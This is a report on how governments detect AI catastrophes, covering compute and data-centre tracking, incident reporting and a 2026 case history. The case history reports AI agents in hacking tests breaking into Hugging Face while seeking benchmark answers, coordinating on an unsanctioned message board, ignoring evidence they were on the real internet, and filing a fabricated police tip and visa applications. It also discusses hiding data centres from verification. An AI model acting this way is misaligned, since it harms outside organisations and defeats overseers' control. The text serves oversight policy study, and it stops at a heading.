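# Which AI catastrophes government oversight would detect early, and which it would miss

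## What does it take for a government to see an AI catastrophe coming?

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each knows far more about its own models than any public authority does, so governments have to get critical information about frontier AI from these companies. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, contrasts this with earlier technologies that the US government funded and helped to develop.

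Government visibility is what public authorities can learn, from any source, about how AI is developed and used. Governments have tried to increase it because some researchers and AI developers think advanced AI could contribute to mass deaths or other irreversible harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, acknowledges that the probability of such harm is disputed. This uncertainty gives governments more reason to ask whether they would notice the danger if it were real.

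### Four routes to catastrophe

Misuse means that a user deliberately causes harm with an AI system. The standard example is someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards and obtains help with a biological weapon. A laboratory accident is harm or unauthorised access that results from a failure of isolation, configuration or security while an AI company trains, tests or internally uses a model. For example, an engineer might leave a network connection open during a hacking test, and an agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) might then break into a real company's server instead of a simulated one.

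A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developer did not intend, such as an AI research assistant that copies itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced. In a power grab, a company, officials or a small group use AI to seize control of a state or society illegitimately. An example would be a president who replaces reluctant soldiers and civil servants with obedient AI agents and then ignores an election result.

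The routes overlap. When an agent leaves a badly isolated test, the incident is partly an accident, because the isolation failed. The agent's behaviour is also evidence about alignment, because a system with the intended aims might have stopped at the open connection, though it might not have if nothing indicated where the exercise ended. Investigators cannot settle that question by inspecting the network settings, a difficulty that arose in the accidents of 2026. Model theft also combines routes, since a security failure at the developer gives a stranger the means of misuse.

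Authorities need to classify a loss of control correctly because the remedy depends on the type. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which a system intentionally works against human control, from accidental loss of control, which can happen when many agents interact too fast for people to intervene. Accidental loss of control calls for something like a circuit breaker, while adversarial loss of control calls for an escalating response. An authority that mistakes a misaligned system for a configuration error may fix the configuration and leave the system running.

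### Four channels of visibility

Compute tracking means monitoring AI chips, data centres and large training runs. An export agency does this when it learns of a shipment of 10,000 processors to a new data centre. A disclosure duty is a legal requirement to publish or file information about models and their risks, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a law might require a developer to publish its procedure for testing new models for weapons knowledge. An incident report is a notice to an authority about a particular failure, misuse or near miss (a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not). A developer files one when it tells a public office that an outsider has copied a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it.

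Testing access is permission for a government or outside evaluator to examine a model. It can range from ordinary queries to the model's weights, training data and logs. In May 2026 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers measure abilities that the safeguards would normally block.

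Warnings also come from sources such as whistleblowers, intelligence services and the press. Bommasani and colleagues observe that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms.

Four public bodies receive much of the information. The US body CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, tests frontier models, as does the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law. The American arrangements are still changing. A White House task force has 120 days to make recommendations, and according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new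 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its remit includes how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

### Capability, intention and event

An authority can see what a system or group could do (a capability), what it is trying to do (an intention) or what has happened (an event). The channels differ in which of these they mainly show.

Compute tracking gives indirect evidence of capability. The size of a chip cluster indicates how large a model its owner could train, but almost nothing about what the owner intends to do with it. Access to test a model shows its capability more directly. Disclosure rules mostly reveal what developers say they intend, including how they plan to test their models and what findings would make them hold one back. Since stated intentions may differ from real ones, Bommasani and colleagues want a "trust but verify" approach, with outside checks on what developers claim.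 Incident reports show what has already happened.

Three of the four routes to catastrophe depend on a hidden intention, which no channel can reveal directly. Testers may establish months ahead that a model can help with a weapon without learning which of its millions of users will try. The problem is worse with misaligned systems, because the hidden intention belongs to the system being tested. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI assistant sometimes tries to deceive people or hack its data centre, for no apparent reason, but is otherwise helpful. The company's evaluators do not think they could tell if the assistant were lying.

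For power grabs, CSET proposes that the public should know who has access to frontier capabilities, especially ones like hacking and military strategy that could help individuals consolidate power. Outsiders would still have to guess how those people intend to use them.

### Detection as a chain

A government can respond to a danger only if the danger leaves a trace, someone records it, someone recognises what it means, the news reaches an authority, and the authority understands it in time to act.

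When a user gets help with a pathogen from a commercial chatbot, the conversation leaves a record on the developer's servers. If the user instead runs a downloaded model on a private computer, neither the developer nor the government has anything to read. Where records do exist, the developer must keep and search them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers may lack the resources to collect and document what a reporting scheme asks for. They add that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, which would leave the government without the results those tests would have produced.

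Someone must recognize that a series of innocent-looking questions could, taken together, help a person build a weapon, and that warning must then reach the government. In a scenario constructed by Wasil and colleagues, worried employees could have warned the government but did not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously. They therefore propose regular government interviews with developers' staff and a hotline staffed by trained experts. Even a legal duty to report does not guarantee that the government receives the information. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting, for instance of adverse reactions to vaccines.

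Kolt and colleagues write that an office receiving reports needs the security to protect them, the technical competence to interpret them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. Even a competent office can miss the one report that matters if the reporting rules are too broad. Bommasani and colleagues note that in other fields, overly inclusive criteria risk burying useful reports among irrelevant ones.

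Some invented numbers show how quickly small weaknesses accumulate. Suppose that each of the five links holds in 80% of cases and that the links are independent. The chance that the whole chain holds is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

If detecting a danger depends on five links that each work 80% of the time, the system would miss about two dangers in three. Making one link perfect would raise the share it detects from 33% to only 41%. If one link works only 10% of the time and the others stay at 80%, the system would detect about 4% of dangers, even with a capable authority at the end of the chain.

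The links are probably not independent, because one cause can break several of them. A developer that keeps poor logs is also likely to be slow to recognise trouble and reluctant to report it. Suppose that half of all dangers arise at careful developers, where each link holds 95% of the time, and half at careless ones, where each holds 65% of the time. Each link still holds 80% of the time on average, but the whole chain holds in about 77% of cases at the careful developers and 12% at the careless ones, or 44% overall. That is higher than the 33% expected if the links were independent, but most of the misses are at the careless developers, where a government would most want to catch something. Multiplying the links' percentages is reliable only if each one is measured on cases where the earlier links held, and nobody has such figures for AI.

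A government also gains less from having several channels if they rely on the same source. Two independent channels that each catch 33% of dangers would together catch about 55%. But disclosure, incident reports and testing access all rely heavily on the developer's cooperation, so one uncooperative company can weaken all three. Compute tracking can also use information from chip makers and data-centre operators.

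### Lead time

Lead time is the time from when a warning reaches an authority able to act until the harm occurs or a step is taken that cannot be undone. Suppose that thieves copy a model's weights on 1 March, the developer notices on 10 March and tells an agency on 20 March, and someone uses the model in an attack on 1 September. Measured to the attack, the lead time is more than five months. If the aim was to keep the model out of circulation, the copying was the irreversible step, and the warning came 19 days too late. If the agency had no power to act, lead time would not start until the warning reached an authority that did.

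Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sorts the developments that could deprive governments of control over AI by how reversible they are. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, and training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, but a few can run the finished model, and no method exists for proving that a developer has deleted every copy. A warning about such a model may therefore be far more useful during training than a month afterward.

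Barnett also concedes that the points of no return are unclear. Nobody knows what a system will be able to do until its developer has trained it, so an authority may identify a point of no return only after someone has passed it. He concludes that governments should act early. The strength of this argument depends on the drawbacks of early action. Barnett, who has also written on how states could halt AI development, judges the drawbacks of his own proposals to be relatively small.

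*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes a narrower rule for acting before harm occurs. It would justify escalation when the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The last condition fits the pathogen case well, because the developer sees the conversation but never the laboratory. Public health has a precedent for acting early, since international rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, whereas current AI laws are mostly triggered only after harm has occurred.

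### The case for visibility

Most safeguards address only one route to catastrophe. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing about a president with an army of AI agents. Information about what models can do, who uses them and how they fail is relevant to every route, including those nobody has thought of. Kolt and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2024, under the name "regulatory visibility". They argued that policymakers cannot choose sensible objectives, let alone build institutions to pursue them, without knowing how a technology works and how people use it. They wanted developers to report near misses and dangerous capabilities as well as actual harm, because existing incident databases covered only tangible harm from deployed systems.

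This might work across routes because, according to Bommasani and colleagues, a reporting system defined by bad outcomes can reveal new sources of risk without requiring regulators to name them beforehand. Barnett is concerned with the option to stop AI development. He writes that a government that cannot see into that development might not know a catastrophically dangerous model existed until its developer had trained and released it. Some of the companies under scrutiny agree in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, acknowledges that effective governance "requires visibility" into frontier capabilities.

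The evidence for this is mostly by analogy with aviation, finance, medicine and the oil companies that understood climate change before the public did. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure.

The basic objection is that a government could detect a catastrophe coming and still be unable to act. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers a simple test, which is to imagine that an unreleased frontier model copies itself today to rented cloud servers, then ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for responding and what legal powers that agency would need. A government could have a good answer to the first question and none to the other two. OpenAI's proposal would leave a similar gap, because the federal testing centre would evaluate the most capable models and recommend mitigations but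 have no power to block a release. Some scholars go further and describe "transparency washing", in which the pursuit of openness replaces substantive change. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone is often insufficient, and recommend a concrete plan for using what developers disclose.

That reply works where the authority wants to prevent the harm and lacks only the means, but not where the authority is part of the danger. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how CAISSI, after it had stopped publishing its research, was asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. A shorter path to the president might well save time when the warning is about misuse, but a warning that officials plan to seize power with AI would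 reach the wrong people.

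## What can tracking chips and training runs reveal?

Compute tracking depends the least of the four channels on what AI companies choose to disclose. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. A handful of factories make these chips, and running them takes large buildings and a lot of electricity. Customs records, power connections and satellite images can each show part of this infrastructure without the developer's help.

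### The size of a training run

Regulators measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets one of 10²⁶. Analysts count chips in "H100-equivalents", named after the H100, a widely used Nvidia processor.

Suppose that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a fifth of the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, which is nearly 8,000 years of work for a single chip. A developer who wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, needs

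2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts, including servers and network switches. On those figures, the run would draw between 29 and 43 megawatts for more than three months, which would be hard to hide.

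Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, can be far smaller. A job of 10²² operations on eight chips takes 10²² ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 36 days. Eight chips fit in one server and draw roughly as much power as a home electric car charger, so nobody outside the building would notice. Small jobs can still be dangerous. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power.

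### Following the chips

It is feasible to count new AI chips at the factory because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. If someone gathered a million chips into large clusters, they could carry out more than 30 of the 100-day runs above at once.

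Export records also show a chip's first destination, which may not be the final one. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have responded by sending chips through shell companies and third countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

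Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undetected cases. It also estimated the size of the Chinese grey market from the number of sellers and how much each one sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but the interval is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

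One of those allegations shows how records can expose a diversion. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An investigator could then ask where the other 50,000 went, though the gap does not prove that they went to China. By then, the chips may have been running elsewhere for months.

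Two American bills would make such gaps easier to find. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward whistleblowers who report smuggling. It passed the Senate in May 2026, but the House still had to act, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). The proposed Chip Security Act would make location checks standard on exported chips. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues for the bill but overstates the problem when it claims that the United States has "no idea where they go" once chips leave the country. Epoch AI has traced many chips to their owners, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could get around location checks by faking a chip's location, because current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent tampering.

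Export records reveal even less about a developer that rents its chips. US rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power located outside China, subject to restrictions on its use and checks against sanctions lists. The cloud provider knows who is paying, but the government may not. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how Chinese companies use American chips unless it requires something like banks' "know your customer" checks.

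The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would require cloud providers to report foreign customers who train AI models. A newer bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would instead let the department regulate remote access to controlled chips. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, and the law firm Latham & Watkins described it as awaiting action in a Senate committee. Another firm, Freshfields, gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Even then, its coverage could have gaps. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, argues that the Senate version covers customers who rent bare hardware but misses the same customers when they train a model on a managed platform.

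### Finding the building

A data centre is easier to find than the chips inside it. In the United States, a developer usually needs an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application may include the number of generators, the site's owner and even blueprints. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. These local permit requirements are in force, but localities differ in how they publish the documents, and the permits cover pollution and construction rather than AI.

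Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts combine such documents with satellite images to map AI data centres. They find candidate sites through company announcements, news stories, social media posts and existing databases. They look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The number and size of the cooling units indicate how much heat the site can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can use. The analysts estimate the number of chips from that power and from what they know of the owner's chip purchases.

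The estimates are good enough to separate a frontier-scale site from a modest one. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts would usually use between about 70 and 140. Six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Analysts make larger mistakes when they misread the equipment. They first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

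The project began with 13 of the largest American sites. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, and many of the missing ones are probably below 100 megawatts.

The same method also works on a rival state's territory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supports 170 megawatts of computing. An August 2026 image showed coloured streaks from moving cooling fans, which Epoch AI took as a sign that one building was operating. If Huawei's chips sustained the speed assumed above, the whole site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

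Satellites can photograph land clearing and new roofs many months before a site opens, and Epoch AI already projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. But the images mostly show capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that they can distinguish AI data centres from others, and Epoch AI often cannot tell who uses a site because AI companies and cloud providers tend to keep their rental agreements secret.

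### Hiding a data centre

These methods work best on large sites when nobody is trying to defeat them. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment looks increasingly ordinary. The last column of the table uses the chip speed assumed earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Operations in 100 days |
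|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | 3.5 × 10²³ |

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. The limit comes from a single image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The largest of the four used 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be well under 10. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than public researchers.

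Even so, satellites could miss some training runs that cross the legal thresholds. A run of 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross the EU's threshold, needs only about 2,900 chips for 100 days and draws three or four megawatts. A developer with 10,000 chips could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about 290 days at a site no larger than the smallest that satellites reliably reveal.

Electricity records could help identify data centres, which draw a high, steady load, unlike most commercial buildings. Getting the records requires the power company's cooperation, which a hostile state would refuse. They also produce false alarms, because 137 American cryptocurrency mines use power in a similar pattern. A data centre drawing only 100 kilowatts would be hard to pick out among millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

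A government that tries to conceal a site could hide a bigger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Teague and colleagues examined a data centre of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and heat sensors would probably miss the site unless it was in shallow, calm water. The main obstacle is maintenance, because many common network repairs need someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

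Building the underwater site would also be hard to hide. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide. Perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables, and these ships normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide a data centre underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. An authority is therefore most likely to find a hidden data centre during construction.

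*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends running whistleblower programmes, collecting documents from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment, and checking building designs for hidden rooms. These methods may reveal what images miss. Whistleblowers would remain useful even if a developer spread its work over many small clusters, because a very dispersed project would need many accomplices.

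### Notices and thresholds

Regulators can learn from a developer's notice about a training run that leaves no outward sign. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025, and because developers plan their runs in advance, a notice could arrive before training ends. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define which models and developers it covers. It does not require a notice when a run crosses that threshold, so the state learns about the model from the developer's later publications and filings.

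The US federal government briefly imposed a broader reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department began to require them in January 2024 under the Defense Production Act of 1950. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists what companies had to report: planned frontier training runs, protections against theft, large data centres and the results of safety tests. The public learned little from this, and the department would not name the companies that had to comply, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the scheme. The federal government then had to rely largely on what developers agreed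 to share.

Critics doubt that a count of operations should trigger such duties. Ball points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold soon covers small firms that may lack the means to comply. He writes that many existing thresholds would also have missed reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Developers now update their models almost weekly, so it is unclear when one model ends and another begins. He would instead regulate the companies, including every model they build for internal use.

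Belfield defends the computing threshold as a first filter that helps a government decide where to look more closely. He agrees that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover a model's capabilities only after training or releasing it, whereas they know beforehand how much computing they plan to use. The threshold also spares most of the industry, because only a few companies can afford frontier runs, and they carry out only one or two a year.

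Belfield's filter is hard to replace as a way of giving early notice. A rule for frontier companies still has to identify them, and a newcomer's large training run may be the first sign that the rule should cover it. Ball's objection is stronger against a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe. A sensible authority could use the threshold to decide when to start asking a company questions, and then follow its other models whatever their size.

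The filter will weaken as training becomes more efficient. According to Barnett, estimates suggest that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about seven months to two years. Developers may also learn to split a large run among many data centres, each too small to attract attention. Governments could then lower the threshold, limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but each step is more intrusive and a skilled adversary might evade it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to hold up better than searching for hidden sites, because inspectors can follow each chip from the factory, even if a dangerous run needs only a few.

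### Evidence about the four routes

Compute tracking is most useful for showing who could build a frontier model, and where. It can alert a government to a rival state's programme years before the first training run, or to a company that is buying far more chips than its known business needs. Such a concentration of chips may be an early sign of a power grab or equally preparation for a popular chatbot, and the data centre would look the same from outside in either case. A satellite also would not reveal that a company or ministry had diverted part of a known cluster to a secret project.

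Tracking chips and training runs does little to reveal misuse, beyond identifying new models that deserve testing. An attacker can use a commercial chatbot without owning any special chips, or run a downloaded model on a small machine. Laboratory accidents are equally hard to detect this way, because a badly configured test environment does not change the number of chips in a building or its electricity use.

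A misaligned model uses the same chips and power as a well-behaved one. If it copied itself to rented servers, the cloud provider's records might show an unfamiliar customer, but running a trained model takes so few chips that the rental could look routine.

More detailed monitoring would narrow some of these gaps. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised reports on how much of the hardware is in use. He also describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was busy, but nothing about the model it was helping to train.

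## How did governments learn of the 2026 laboratory accidents?

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly got into real computer systems while their developers were training or testing them. Compute tracking does not reveal such accidents, so governments relied on someone to report them, and in most known cases they found out weeks or months later.

### The breach of Hugging Face

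Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the systems behind the site. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI concluded in its technical report that they were looking for the test's answers. A research model that the company never intended to release carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

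OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents probing the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal server failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, and the next day OpenAI reported the flaw involved to the maker of the server's software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents had built a message board, or understand why it mattered.

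Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, using a monitoring system in which language models sort through security signals. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had also reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them or who had started them.

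OpenAI did not recognise its own agents in that description. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised from this reply that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

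Law enforcement heard of the attack within five days of the first break-in on 11 July, but nobody connected it to OpenAI until nine days after the break-in. Hugging Face could lock the attacking agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down. OpenAI kept running agents in the meantime, and on 19 July agents in other test runs gained extensive control over part of its research infrastructure. OpenAI began disabling the test on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July.

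An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The earliest notice with a known date, however, came from the victim.

Fuller accounts appeared on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days at OpenAI's offices. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the unsanctioned message board. He notes that OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the signals of May and June, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff missed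 comes mainly from OpenAI.

Those signals are the closest any of the accidents came to giving a government advance warning. If OpenAI had told a capable authority about the 27 June alert, that authority would have had 14 days before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

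### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI found the incident in August, when it reviewed old records in response to the Hugging Face breach. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing a public mailbox.

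The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox. He said he had expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, accepted that it should have acted much faster. OpenAI is working with the Australian government on recommendations for formal reporting procedures.

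Other governments took the case as a warning. On 13 October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Lehane promised to alert affected agencies in Singapore once OpenAI was confident that an incident had occurred, but did not commit to a deadline. He said some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to know at once.

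If the reporting deadline starts only once the developer is confident that an incident occurred, the developer decides when it starts. A company can suspect an incident for weeks before it is sure. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's responders had linked the alert of 27 June to agents in a hacking test, but they had no confirmed outside victim to notify. Lehane compared the rules he wants to the established practice for reporting software flaws. OpenAI had followed that practice on 6 July, when it told a supplier about a flaw within a day of finding the compromised server.

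### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found the cases in transcripts, which record what its models wrote and did during hacking tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April.

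The cause was partly a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the misunderstanding left the test environments with a live connection. An inspector who read only the test instructions would have concluded that the models could not reach anyone outside the test.

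Anthropic later judged that the models' behaviour was also at fault. Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. An authority told only about a faulty connection would have missed these problems with the models' behaviour.

A fourth breach had happened in January, before the other three. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system during a hacking test. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the batch that contained this case. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review helped expose the incident.

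In late July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly acknowledged containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed nothing similar at that point. They could still have had such failures, because a company that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents that were much less serious but directly involved government websites. On 18 July, a Claude model taking a test invented a witness account and submitted it to a Philadelphia website that collects tips about unsolved murders. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion article that draws on a police statement, says that a spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police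 on 7 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable".

Claude had also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Accounts agree that Claude submitted one in May and 19 in August, but they differ on the year of the 19. PJ Media dates them to August 2025, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026, after the single application. If the 2025 date is right, those 19 went unnoticed for more than a year.

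Reports give different dates for when Anthropic first told Washington, apparently because it told the affected department a day before it told the White House. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, cites a State Department official who said that the company contacted the department on Thursday, 8 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a White House statement of 9 October that Anthropic had contacted the new Super Intelligence Force "earlier today". The Philadelphia police had heard a day before the State Department.

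According to the White House, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The Super Intelligence Force responded on 9 October by declaring that companies must notify affected parties and repair the damage, but it named no penalty for companies that did not.

### Delay in noticing and delay in telling

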